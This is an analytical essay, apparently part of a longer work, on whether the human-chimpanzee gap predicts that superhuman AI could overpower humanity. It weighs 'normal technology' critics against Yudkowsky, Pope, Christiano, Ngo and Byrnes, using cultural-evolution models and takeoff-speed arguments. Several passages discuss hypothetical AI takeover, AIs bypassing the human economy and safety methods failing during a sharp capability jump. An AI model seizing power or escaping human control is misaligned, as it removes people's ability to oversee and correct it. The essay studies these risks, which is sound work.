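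Electricity is his example of the last stage. Factory owners first tried to swap their steam engines for electric generators, which didn't work. It took about forty years to learn that electric power can go wherever a factory needs it, which let owners rearrange the whole building around an assembly line. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers. On this view, a laboratory that builds a far better AI has completed only one stage and can't complete the others by itself.

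Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the argument from chimpanzees in the essay. They say the issue is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment and distinguish from intelligence. They think human power comes from technology, not biology. In the keynote, Narayanan says our learning and tools would make us superintelligent compared with a visitor from the ancient past. This is the argument from constancy again, and it also leaves open how much power better brains would have added.

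In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens asks how people developed technology, if not with intelligence. The essay also answers Patel's point that the most powerful people are not the cleverest. Rulers needn't understand nuclear weapons themselves, but they do need to hire physicists who do. Intelligence could then be necessary for power without being enough, which is also Levy's view of human success. That would give intelligence a larger role than Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on technology suggests.

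They have two doubts about the word "superintelligence." They deny that anyone can rank species on a single scale of intelligence, so talk of a machine far above us on that scale has no clear meaning. They also see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people using AI, because people absorb their tools into their own abilities.

oliviahelens replies to the point about scales by saying that the reader is smarter than a mouse. A comparison needs a common scale only when each side is better at something. If one mind matches or beats another at every ability that matters in some contest, it is ahead however anyone weights those abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reasonably object to loose comparisons between people and uneven AI systems, but they haven't shown that a machine couldn't be better than people at every ability.

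### People with AI against AI alone

Narayanan built his 2026 keynote around their other reason for doubt. He describes a race between people equipped with AI and AI systems acting alone, and thinks people can make sure they win. He calls the outcome "co-superintelligence" and compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who stays in control while the crane does the heavy lifting.

Some of Narayanan's evidence comes from software. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone will take responsibility for. AI speeds up the coding, which he says was only about a third of the work, and he thinks the other parts may be growing. He also finds that AI agents are becoming capable much faster than they are becoming reliable. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy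 rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

A score of 70 per cent can describe two different kinds of agent. One always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks, so its owner can give it those tasks and do the rest some other way. The other has a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, so somebody has to check everything it does. None of the AI agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished between the two.

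But reliability can improve, and chess suggests that human help might then lose its value. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. He maintained for years that such teams beat the strongest computers. According to oliviahelens, the human partner became useless around 2013.

Narayanan and Kapoor know this history and think chess is unusual because computers gain so much there from speed. In many other fields, they say, chance limits performance, and people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

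In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting needs relatively little computation, so expert teams with simple tools can already learn almost everything the data can support. They quote an evolutionary objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, who says that our ancestors on the savanna were under no pressure to get the best possible score in a forecasting contest, so there is little reason to think that human brains reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he misread their claim as one about brains. Better polls and better training improve human forecasts, and AI may help with both.

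This is a clear prediction, and so far the results are mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public but worse than the best human forecasters, and it projected that the models would match the best forecasters around mid-2027. To refute Narayanan and Kapoor, they would have to forecast much better than the best humans.

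In other fields, the supposed limits have already turned out to be only human limits. oliviahelens points out that researchers predicting protein shapes got stuck at about 40 per cent accuracy, until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. In mathematics, AI systems have already produced new proofs, and oliviahelens mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. These results count against Narayanan's claim in his keynote that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great science, though he allowed for a few exceptions. They count less against his claim about work that is hard to evaluate, because he argued that AI does best at tasks with checkable answers, and few answers are more checkable than proofs.

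Another problem with the claim that people with AI outperform AI alone is that it is, in oliviahelens's words, "approximately true by construction", because Narayanan and Kapoor credit every improvement in AI to the people who use it. If time doesn't matter, a manager who can reject an AI's advice, and knows when to, will decide at least as well as the AI. This is true even if the manager should accept the advice every time, as a centaur chess player now should. But a manager who always accepts the advice adds nothing but delay, and controls the company in name only. For the claim to bear on takeover, people must contribute something that makes up for the time they take.

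*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar worry about an interview in which Narayanan describes a future where chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. The writer doubts that "normal technology" is a good name for systems that can do this.

### A tool that plans and acts

The most serious objection to the comparison with electricity is that electricity never acted on its own initiative. oliviahelens says that earlier technologies gave people better ways to act on the world with their minds, while AI can act on the world itself. Factories took forty years to electrify properly because people had to work out how to rearrange them. On this view, slow adoption mainly reflects the institutions adopting a technology, not the technology itself. An AI agent that could plan, buy and hire might not have to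 wait for existing companies to reorganize, since it could help set up new ones designed around AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond that people decide what AI may do. They offer "normal technology" partly as a recommendation, and in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay they describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". In the keynote, Narayanan says that a future in which AIs own companies and hire and fire people would already be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government, even if the AIs had good aims. He wants laws and politics to prevent it, though he admits this will be hard. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor add that people can keep control of AI without first giving it the right aims, and that this doesn't seem particularly difficult.

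They may be right about what people should do, but the history of technology is weak evidence that people will do it, because factory owners could never let electricity run the business. If companies that hand more decisions to AI make more money, other companies will be under pressure to copy them, and the leaks that Hanson finds reassuring would help them do it.

The AI Futures Project makes a different objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's limits irrelevant. A loop of a sort already exists. According to oliviahelens, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has written about 90 per cent of its own code. This resembles Hanson's UberTool, except that Anthropic sells the tool and its rivals have similar ones. A company that kept its best tools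 for its own researchers would be a closer match.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the most important bottlenecks are outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. New medicines, for instance, often need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of people. Narayanan argues that self-improvement, humanlike ability, economic transformation and superintelligence are separate kinds of progress, and that none implies any other. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

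The bottlenecks also depend on what the AI is trying to do. Clinical trials delay a company that wants to sell a safe drug, and customers who are slow to buy delay a company that wants to make a profit. An AI system attempting a takeover would not need regulators' approval or satisfied customers, but it would still need energy, machines and someone or something to operate them.

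## The reply: the capacity for culture belongs to minds

A human baby who grows up in a foreign country picks up its language, tools and manners about as easily as the local children do. People have also raised chimpanzees at home, among human tools and patient teachers. Some of these chimpanzees learned a good deal, but none became a working member of human society. The child and the chimpanzees had the same culture available to them, so the difference in how much they took up must come from a difference between the animals themselves, probably mostly in their minds.

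Yudkowsky's reply to the cultural-evolution objection starts from this comparison. He can grant that people owe their power to culture, but he needs four further claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true. The first is that a mental difference explains why humans have cumulative culture and chimpanzees don't. The second is that the capacity behind it comes in degrees, and humans don't have the highest possible degree. The third is that a superhuman AI would have more of it than humans have. The fourth is that the AI could start from the culture people have already recorded, so it wouldn't have to repeat the last 50,000 years. If all four are true, the critics are right that culture gave humans their great advantage, but they haven't given any reason to think that humans would keep it.

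Yudkowsky still gives human intelligence this central place. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, open their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a chapter called "Humanity's Special Power". According to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*, the chapter discusses what intelligence is, whether machines could become smarter than humans, and whether there is a practical limit to how smart anything can get.

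### Why chimpanzees don't join in

Scientists who stress culture mostly agree that human minds are unusual. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) quotes Henrich as saying that human cultural capacities arose as "a specialized product of natural selection". He denies only that they were a by-product of intelligence. Scientific American's *What Made Us Unique* credits culture with our large brains and intelligence. On either account, humans now have brains that are good at culture, and chimpanzees don't.

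The two sides disagree about what the capacity for culture consists of. If it consists of specialized abilities, such as copying closely and wanting to teach, a machine could reason brilliantly and still lack it. A defender of the reply can answer that engineers could build those abilities too, and that language models already learn from human writing. But a high score on a reasoning test wouldn't show that a machine had those abilities.

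A more radical doubt is that culture might accumulate without any special mental capacity. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises this possibility and investigates it in baboons with a transmission chain, in which each individual learns from the behaviour of the one before. However, the researchers create the chain by presenting one animal's behaviour to the next, which nobody does for wild baboons. If accumulation needs only a reliable chain, we still have to explain why humans form such chains unaided and other primates rarely do. The explanation could again be something in their minds.

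Yudkowsky explored the comparison with chimpanzees in *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue between two imaginary observers who have watched the whole history of the universe and just noticed early humans. The Believer expects brains with language to design complex machines within millennia, or even centuries. The Skeptic finds this absurd, because natural selection takes millions of years to do comparable work and animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything similar. The Skeptic also asks how these creatures could make anything intricate when they can't control the molecular machinery that builds proteins, and the Believer can only answer that they will think of a way.

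The Skeptic then asks why chimpanzees wouldn't take part. He argues that they share about 95 per cent of the human genome, so they should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas, and that trade is worthwhile even with a partner who is worse at everything. The Believer replies that the effort of explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will outweigh anything the chimpanzee can offer in return, and guesses why a small difference in brains might matter so much. For example, learning might compound during childhood, or one missing part might stop the whole system from working. Yudkowsky doesn't choose among these guesses.

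The dialogue makes it easier to imagine a change that nobody would have predicted from earlier trends, but it doesn't show how likely such a change is. When a reader asked how this was not a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it was one and wrote, "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended."

Hanson commented that the boundary between species had been crucial. Early humans' brain improvements couldn't pass to chimpanzees, so they spread only as humans themselves spread. But among humans, innovations spread from one group to another. Yudkowsky replied that a person couldn't adopt an AI's improvements to its own mind, such as a better algorithm for the cortex. If he is right, humans might be in the position chimpanzees are in now, living beside a fast-growing culture that they can't join. Rival AIs might still be able to adopt the improvements, so Yudkowsky's argument is a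 better reason to fear for humans than to expect a single AI to win.

### Yudkowsky's test

In his 2017 reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky says that anyone who argues against superhuman intelligence should explain why the same argument doesn't also rule out humans greatly surpassing chimpanzees. A chimpanzee philosopher reasoning like Chollet could point out that intelligence depends on its environment, that every animal is part of a larger ecology, and that even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets. These premises are all true, and they would seem to show that no primate could reach the Moon, although humans have.

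The test works well against very general arguments, such as the claim that no mind can go far beyond its surroundings, because humans are a counterexample. It works less well against Levy, who would say that humans surpassed chimpanzees because humans had cumulative culture and chimpanzees had little or none. A superhuman machine would face people who already have cumulative culture, so the machine's advantage would have to come from something else.

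One of Yudkowsky's own illustrations helps Levy's case. In the MIRI reply, he notes that people in 1517 couldn't have recognized the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they didn't know how temperature and pressure are related. He says the gap between humans and chimpanzees is similar but much larger. But people in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017, so the difference between them was cultural.

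### A model of keeping and losing knowledge

Simple arithmetic shows a mistake in the Skeptic's argument about the shared genome. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction f of the knowledge it inherits and adds a fixed amount, a. If one generation has a stock of knowledge K, the next has fK + a. The stock grows until additions equal losses, when a = (1 − f)K, so it settles at K = a/(1 − f).

| Share kept, f | Stock at which knowledge settles | Generations needed to get halfway | Stock after 200 generations, starting from nothing |
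|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10a | 7 | 10a |
| 0.99 | 100a | 69 | 87a |
| 0.999 | 1,000a | 693 | 181a |
| 1 | No limit | – | 200a |

Raising f from 0.9 to 0.99 improves retention by a tenth and makes the final stock ten times as large. If humans have an f of 0.999 and chimpanzees are 95 per cent as good at retention, the chimpanzees' f is about 0.949. If both species invent at the same rate, the chimpanzees' stock settles at just under 20a and the humans' at 1,000a. A small difference in minds could therefore produce a fiftyfold difference in culture.

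The two species plausibly differ a good deal in retention. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* notes that other animals also innovate but seem rarely to transmit complex skills faithfully. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory research, reports that cumulative culture is more likely to develop when people can teach or use language.

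Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, tested the importance of retention in a richer simulation. Each simulated group could invent up to ten simple traits from scratch, and began with two of them. At every step, the group invented another simple trait, combined two traits, modified one or lost one. Less useful traits were more likely to disappear. After 5,000 steps, the researchers combined measures such as the number of traits and their complexity into a single score. The rate of loss, which stood in for fidelity, explained 75 per cent of the variation in that score. The rate of combination explained 30 per cent and the rate of modification 10 per cent, while wholly new invention had no significant effect. (They analysed each rate separately, so the figures add up to more than 100.)

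Cumulative culture developed only when losses made up half of all events or fewer, and it increased sharply when that share fell from 0.5 to 0.4. This threshold is partly built into the model, because a group that loses traits more often than it gains them can't accumulate much. Lewis and Laland therefore ran a second version in which the rates varied independently, and loss still mattered most. The 0.5 threshold is a share of events, so it isn't a value of f, which is the share of knowledge that one generation fails to pass on.

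Lewis and Laland acknowledged that nobody had data on how faithfully different species transmit what they know, so we can't place humans or chimpanzees on their scale. Their model also doesn't let anyone create a complex, highly useful trait from scratch, which they defend by arguing that human inventors seldom do. But critics and defenders disagree about whether a superhuman mind could, and the model can't settle this because it rules out the possibility.

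Fidelity also depends on more than accurate copying. Claidière and Sperber (2009), in *Imitation explains the propagation, not the stability of animal culture*, reviewed experiments on chimpanzees and other animals and concluded that imitation isn't faithful enough to explain why animal traditions last. Learners may help keep traditions stable by working out missing steps for themselves, in which case individual intelligence would raise f. Reasoning and social learning would then be harder to separate than Levy's argument requires.

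### What is left to gain

Critics can use the same model. Humans have already greatly reduced their losses, and much of the reduction came from inventions. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, simulated a population whose stock of tools depends on rates of invention and loss, much as in the simple model. In the simulation, someone occasionally invents something like writing, which makes other inventions less likely to be lost. The stock then rises rapidly to a new level, although nobody's brain has changed.

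Teaching has changed too. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, adults in many hunter-gatherer societies teach by letting children watch, perhaps slowing their movements, while compulsory schooling emerged in response to the Industrial Revolution. So a high f is partly a product of culture, and no mind can raise it above 1.

The last column of the table shows that improving retention may add little. Two hundred generations is about 5,000 years, roughly the age of writing. Over that time, raising f from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the stock almost nine times as large, but going from 0.999 to perfect retention adds only about a tenth. A society with very low losses is still far below its ceiling after 200 generations, so raising the ceiling adds little. Doubling a, by contrast, doubles every figure in the column. If human losses are already this low, an AI would have to outgrow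 human culture mainly by discovering things faster.

The simple model probably understates what faster discovery could do, because real inventors build on what they inherit. In Lewis and Laland's simulation, culture could still level off in groups with a moderate rate of loss if they relied heavily on entirely new inventions, but it could grow exponentially in groups that mostly combined and refined existing traits. Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, similarly found in their own models that transmission alone can't produce exponential growth, which requires existing culture to make people more creative.

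To allow for this, suppose that each generation adds a fraction b of the existing stock instead of a fixed amount. The stock is then multiplied by f + b each generation, and it grows without limit if b exceeds the share lost. If f is 0.999 and b is 0.02, knowledge grows about 43-fold in 200 generations. Perfect retention raises this to 52-fold, whereas doubling b raises it to about 2,100-fold. The critics are therefore right that better retention would add little, but a superhuman mind with a higher b could still accumulate far more knowledge than humans.

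### Knowledge that someone has to learn

A library can preserve a proof for centuries, but a mathematician must still spend time learning it before she can build on it. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2011) models the effort this learning takes. Each simulated person has a fixed amount of effort per lifetime, must learn existing skills in order, and can invent something only with the effort that remains. If a lifetime provides 1,000 units of effort, copying a skill takes 5 and trying to invent one takes 10, progress stops at about 200 skills, because learning the existing skills then takes almost all of a person's effort.

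Mesoudi found signs of this burden in real science. He cites an analysis in which the peak age for major discoveries and inventions rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000, mainly because training took longer. He also found that British mathematics students learned nothing dating from after about 1900, even at master's level.

In his model, adding more people eventually stops helping, because one person can learn only so much. Doubling the amount a person can learn in a lifetime, or halving the effort copying takes, roughly doubles the ceiling. Defenders can reasonably find this encouraging, since the model's bottleneck is inside individual minds. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) likewise assumes that no individual can hold more knowledge than its brain has room for.

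An AI might escape these limits. Yudkowsky points out in the MIRI reply that every newborn human starts from scratch, whereas knowledge held in software can be copied. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, he added that human brains "don't scale and mesh", while people could plausibly just run more and more of an AI. He compared the effect to human communication, "but squared". Ngo objected that neural networks at the time could not easily use extra computing power while running. Developers have since made this possible by letting models reason for longer and by running many copies at once.

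But Mesoudi's model has no specialists. Everyone learns the same sequence of skills from the beginning, whereas a real chemist doesn't need to learn to fly a plane. As Muthukrishna and colleagues note, dividing information among people can let a society's knowledge keep growing after brains have reached their biological limits. A machine that held all of that knowledge in one mind might combine ideas from distant fields more easily, but societies already hold more knowledge than one brain can.

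It is also unclear how much a larger population would help. In a simpler model that Mesoudi adapted from Henrich, the amount each generation adds grows with the logarithm of the population, so going from 100 people to 10,000 less than doubles it. In the version of Kolodny and colleagues' model that leaves out combinations of tools, the final stock of tools grows with the square of the population. A million extra copies of an AI would add rather little under the first assumption but an enormous amount under the second.

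### Starting from the human record

Yudkowsky's example of a machine that did without the human record is again AlphaGo Zero. It became much stronger than the original AlphaGo, which had started with a large store of human games. He says that no human, not even von Neumann, could have reinvented Go strategy alone and then beaten the best players. He sees no strong reason why a more general AI couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning, since humanity also taught itself and "didn't learn from aliens". Humanity did teach itself, but it took a very long time and didn't have the instant results that Go provides.

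The MIRI reply also uses a coin example to illustrate the value of a head start. Someone who has seen a coin land heads M times and tails N times can use Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). Someone else already knows that the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. The second person predicts better at first, but after a couple of hundred flips the advantage has almost disappeared. By analogy, a good enough general learner might soon catch up with people who inherited their knowledge.

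Yudkowsky allows an exception when the first few flips matter greatly for survival. An Arctic winter is such a case. The European explorers who died there might have learned to build good snow houses if they had survived 20 winters of practice. An AI that has read what people wrote about snow houses has much less to learn by trial and error. It would still face the explorers' problem where nobody wrote the knowledge down, or where it could make only one attempt.

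Reading the human record would also only bring an AI roughly level with humanity's written knowledge, which people can read too. To surpass people, it would have to learn more from the record than they do, or add to it faster.

### From "necessary" to "more is better"

Suppose chimpanzees never developed a culture like ours because they lack some mental capacity. That would make the capacity necessary for human power, but it wouldn't follow that doubling the capacity would double the power, or even increase it at all. For example, a lawyer has to be able to read, but reading ten times as fast doesn't make someone ten times as good a lawyer.

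Chollet argues in his essay that a mind needs experience of its environment, and Yudkowsky answers that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot. The same caution applies to Yudkowsky's own side, because humans' need for some capacity for culture doesn't show that a much larger capacity would be much more useful.

Defenders therefore need separate evidence about differences of degree, and Yudkowsky cites the growth of the human brain. Large brains have biological disadvantages, so natural selection would probably not have kept enlarging them over the last few million years unless the benefits were greater. He infers that each addition over this period brought a larger benefit than the one before. The growth is reasonable evidence that larger brains helped our ancestors, although the Skeptic in his dialogue suggests that sexual selection was responsible for it.

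The evolutionary record is weaker evidence about minds beyond ours, because it ends with human brains and reflects reproductive success, which isn't the same as power over other species. Culture may also have supplied part of the benefit of larger brains by giving them more to learn. Muthukrishna and colleagues describe a loop in which accumulating knowledge favours brains that can store and manage more of it, and those brains then help knowledge to accumulate.

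The capacity for culture might also be closer to all-or-nothing than a matter of degree. An article from UC Davis describes chimpanzees that crack nuts with stones. They might find better stones, but as far as anyone knows they can't see the advantage of tying a stick to one. Humans can, and once they have the idea of a handle, they can apply it to throwing and cutting. If what matters is the ability to keep extending ideas in this way, humans already have it, and an AI couldn't surpass them in it the way they surpass chimpanzees, though it could still be faster.

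Greater speed might be enough. In the growth model, a society with a b of 0.02 and another with a b of 0.04 can both go on learning forever, but after 200 generations the second has nearly 50 times as much knowledge as the first. The comparison with chimpanzees can't show whether a superhuman mind would have the higher b, or how long a "generation" would last for an AI. It might last days when the work is writing software and years when it is testing a drug.

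## The middle view: culture was a step that happens once

Someone can accept that chimpanzees lack a mental capacity for culture and still reject the argument from chimpanzees. On this middle view, the capacity mattered because it took humans from accumulating almost no knowledge to accumulating a great deal. An AI starts after that step, in a world of books and laboratories, and so does everyone it would compete with. It may improve on human culture, but it can't have the advantage humans had of being the only ones with culture.

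### From zero to one

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding calls the important differences between humans and chimpanzees "zero-to-one" differences. Humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from each other, and cooperate unusually well within their groups. These traits led to symbolic language, which lets people represent complex ideas and keep developing them, and to technology that builds on earlier technology. Chimpanzees have no physics, while humans can predict the motions of the planets very accurately. A better mind could make those predictions slightly more accurate, but it could not repeat the step from no physics to some physics.

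Vinding also denies that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. He quotes Hanson's remark that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly, so they can apply physics, economics and game theory even to minds far more capable than their own. He concludes that a sudden local takeoff is unlikely, but adds that this is no reason for complacency.

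The fact that a first step can't be repeated doesn't limit the size of later ones. Vinding, for example, describes further growth in energy use as merely quantitative. Humanity uses hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and sunlight brings the Earth roughly 9,000 times as much. A society that captured one per cent of that sunlight would have about 90 times our energy without crossing any zero-to-one threshold. Differences of degree have also decided who controls whom. European colonists took land from peoples who, like them, had language and cumulative technology.

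### What chess ratings measure

Vinding uses chess to challenge a popular picture in which all humans sit close together on a scale of intelligence, with chimpanzees well below them and AI far above. Chess players' Elo ratings predict results. If two ratings differ by D points, the weaker player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), counting a win as one and a draw as a half. A beginner has a rating of about 300, and Magnus Carlsen holds the human record at 2882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would have about 3600. The gap between a beginner and Carlsen would then be more than three times the gap between Carlsen and that machine. Computers could beat novices in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, and they needed about a million times more computing power to do it.

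But most of the human range in chess comes from training and culture rather than differences between brains. Carlsen was once a beginner too, and he improved by practising and by studying what earlier players had worked out. The range therefore shows how far training and culture can take a human brain, which helps the critics, but it provides little evidence about how much a different brain would add. We also can't place chimpanzees on the scale, because they can't learn the rules.

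The ceiling at 3600 is largely a feature of chess, because very strong players usually draw with each other, so even perfect play can't earn a rating far above theirs. The estimate also looks shaky. Some computer rating lists already put the best programs at about that level or above, though those ratings come from games between programs and don't match human ratings exactly.

The supposedly small gap at the top is also large enough to decide almost every game. Carlsen understands chess better than almost anyone who has ever lived, but by the Elo formula, at his peak he would score about 1.6 points in 100 games against a player rated 3600, which might mean three draws and 97 losses. People might similarly understand the principles that govern a powerful AI and still be unable to compete with it.

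In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky conceded that the distance from the "village idiot" to Einstein was a little wider than he used to think, because DeepMind's Go programs had needed a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best. He added that Go had still taken less time than chess. The four decades that chess took therefore reflect partly the width of the human range and partly the pace of research at the time.

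### Learning that died with the learner

The AI researcher Quintin Pope gives a more detailed version of the middle view in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He was responding to people who expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that kept it safe stop working. They often cite human history as a precedent. Pope argues that humans rose so fast for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

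An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies. Its genes survive but change very slowly. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If culture saves even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On this account, humans rose quickly once they began to keep some of what they learned.

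The figure of 100,000 is only illustrative, because it treats one change in one brain as equal to one round of natural selection across a species. Perreault's range maps gave a ratio of about 300, on a different measure. Pope's argument requires only a very large ratio, and either figure would be large enough.

He says AI developers waste nothing comparable. They put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training millions of small ones, deleting them all and then slightly adjusting the design. They usually train each new model from scratch, but it uses several times as much computing power as the last. If each model uses g times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only 1/(g − 1) times as much as the newest. When g is 4, even perfect reuse of the earlier work would add only a third to the newest model's computing power.

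Critics pointed out that other animals also pass on information outside their genes, for instance by teaching their young, yet none of them made the rapid gains that humans did. Pope answered that those channels already carry as much as they can, so they give each generation the same head start, while human culture can pass on a stock of knowledge that keeps growing. He added that he wasn't trying to explain why humans developed such a channel. This leaves a gap in his argument, because it is hard to rule out a similar change in AI without knowing what caused the one in humans.

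Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen in other ways. AIs might speed up AI research, with a sharp rise in progress around the time they contribute more than people do. Or they might gather their own training data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture. His argument therefore removes one reason to expect a sudden jump but doesn't show that there won't be one.

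### What natural selection favoured

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, had already questioned the comparison in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, which he and Yudkowsky debated in 2021. He argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection was not selecting for it, so simple changes that would have made them much better at science or at accumulating culture could go unused for a very long time. Passing on knowledge also helps a group much more than it helps the teacher. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems useful from the start, so they should pick up such improvements as they become available, and usefulness should rise without a sudden jump.

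This is still a very fast rise by ordinary standards. Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3 per cent annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

Ngo examined the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and found it plausible but far from convincing. He doubted that anyone watching chimpanzees would have predicted how much cultural learning could do for them without having seen an example. Researchers can also overlook big opportunities, as many did when they dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of early ones. Ngo gave a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, but only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change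 to AI. Neural networks also get their abilities from training rather than directly from engineers' designs, and training may reward whatever is easiest to measure, much as natural selection rewarded something other than technology.

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that chimpanzees are of little use because their minds aren't general. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, yet those brains could also build nuclear plants, with new ways of thinking but no new "brainware". He infers that a small change in a mind's design can open up many fields at once. Human history is good evidence that such changes exist, but weaker evidence that AI developers will find one suddenly. Yudkowsky grants that the path should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for generality.

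### People who fill the gaps

Ngo told Yudkowsky in 2021 that he had once found the argument "humans rose suddenly, so AIs will too" fairly compelling. He became less convinced after studying the details, because a sharp cultural shift had helped cause the human rise and would be absent from AI training. Yudkowsky replied that systems often contain thresholds, and that AI's future looks smooth only to people who don't yet know what will happen. He said the right lesson from human history was to "guess some weird thresholds will also pop up".

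Ngo answered that people will do whatever early AIs can't. A system that can do most of a job is already useful if a person can do the rest. Early humans had no such help, and Ngo thinks they would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had taught them culture.

Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said something like this was why he expected AI to have little effect on economic output until it was powerful enough to bypass the human economy. Before then, he thought, companies would add one AI ability to a mostly human industry and be content with the profits.

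An example shows what each of them gets right. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a person takes an hour over each while an AI takes a minute. An AI that can do only 19 of the steps can't finish the job alone. With people filling the gaps, the job shrinks from 20 hours to about 10 when the AI can do half the steps, and to 79 minutes when it can do 19. The AI becomes useful gradually, as Ngo expects. But when it learns the last step and no longer needs a person, the time falls from 79 minutes to 20, making the work almost four times as fast. Gap-filling therefore smooths the early part of AI's rise much better than the end, and the end matters more for takeover.

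Since 2021, AI has mostly advanced in the way Ngo described, with people checking and completing its work. He also predicted in that conversation that AI could do mathematics, like Go, without deep, general thought. AI systems have since proved important new results without becoming equally capable in everything else. This is only weak evidence against a single threshold beyond which AI becomes capable in every field at once, because Yudkowsky also thought that mathematics needed less depth than science.

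### Farming and science

People took up farming, and much later science, with roughly the brains they already had. A commenter on *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of Pope's essay, counted at least two sharp left turns in human history. The commenter found Pope's account of how people came to behave in modern ways plausible, but asked why abilities jumped again once enough of those people were living together.

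These later leaps support the critics' argument from constancy, but they also weaken the claim that culture was a step that happens only once. The first farmers inherited language, tools and traditions, as AI does on the middle view, yet they still crossed another threshold. Vinding could answer that farming and science belong to the same long step, since he dates the great change to the period between early humans and today's. But then the step may not be over, and AIs could take part in the rest of it.

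The later leaps give less support to the idea that a single AI would win. In Hanson's account of farming and industry, many groups shared the gains, though latecomers often lost out.

Steven Byrnes, who also studies AI safety, replied to Pope in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He says that progress requires people to produce and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. In his view, Pope explains only how people pass on ideas, which language models already do much like humans. Byrnes imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them new data. Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that publicly available models could not do this to any significant degree, because a model that noticed a mistake in one session could not correct its permanent knowledge. He also argues that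 the human transition was not a one-time change from no science to some, because people are still selecting ideas and building on them. He expects the next 100,000 years to bring even more surprising changes than the last 100,000.

### Would shared memory be another threshold?

If Byrnes is right, AI might still have a threshold of its own to cross. A language model can work out a great deal during a session and keep none of it afterwards, which resembles the waste Pope attributes to animals. Pope's claim that AI leaves no comparable resource unused was about the computing power used in training. It doesn't cover what models learn during a session, although companies can recover some of that by training later models on the output of earlier ones.

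Researchers call the ability to keep and use such experience "continual learning". EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reports on a transcript, attributed to the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, that describes continual learning as central to the company's research. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

One common approach is to leave the model unchanged and let it write notes. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes one such product and reports that the Japanese company Rakuten used it to reduce its agents' first-pass errors by 97 per cent. Anthropic (2026) has also added a process it calls "dreaming", which checks and enriches an agent's memory between sessions. The Rakuten figure comes from a company promoting its product, and it concerns agents that avoid repeating their own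 mistakes, which is useful but far from knowledge that improves over many generations.

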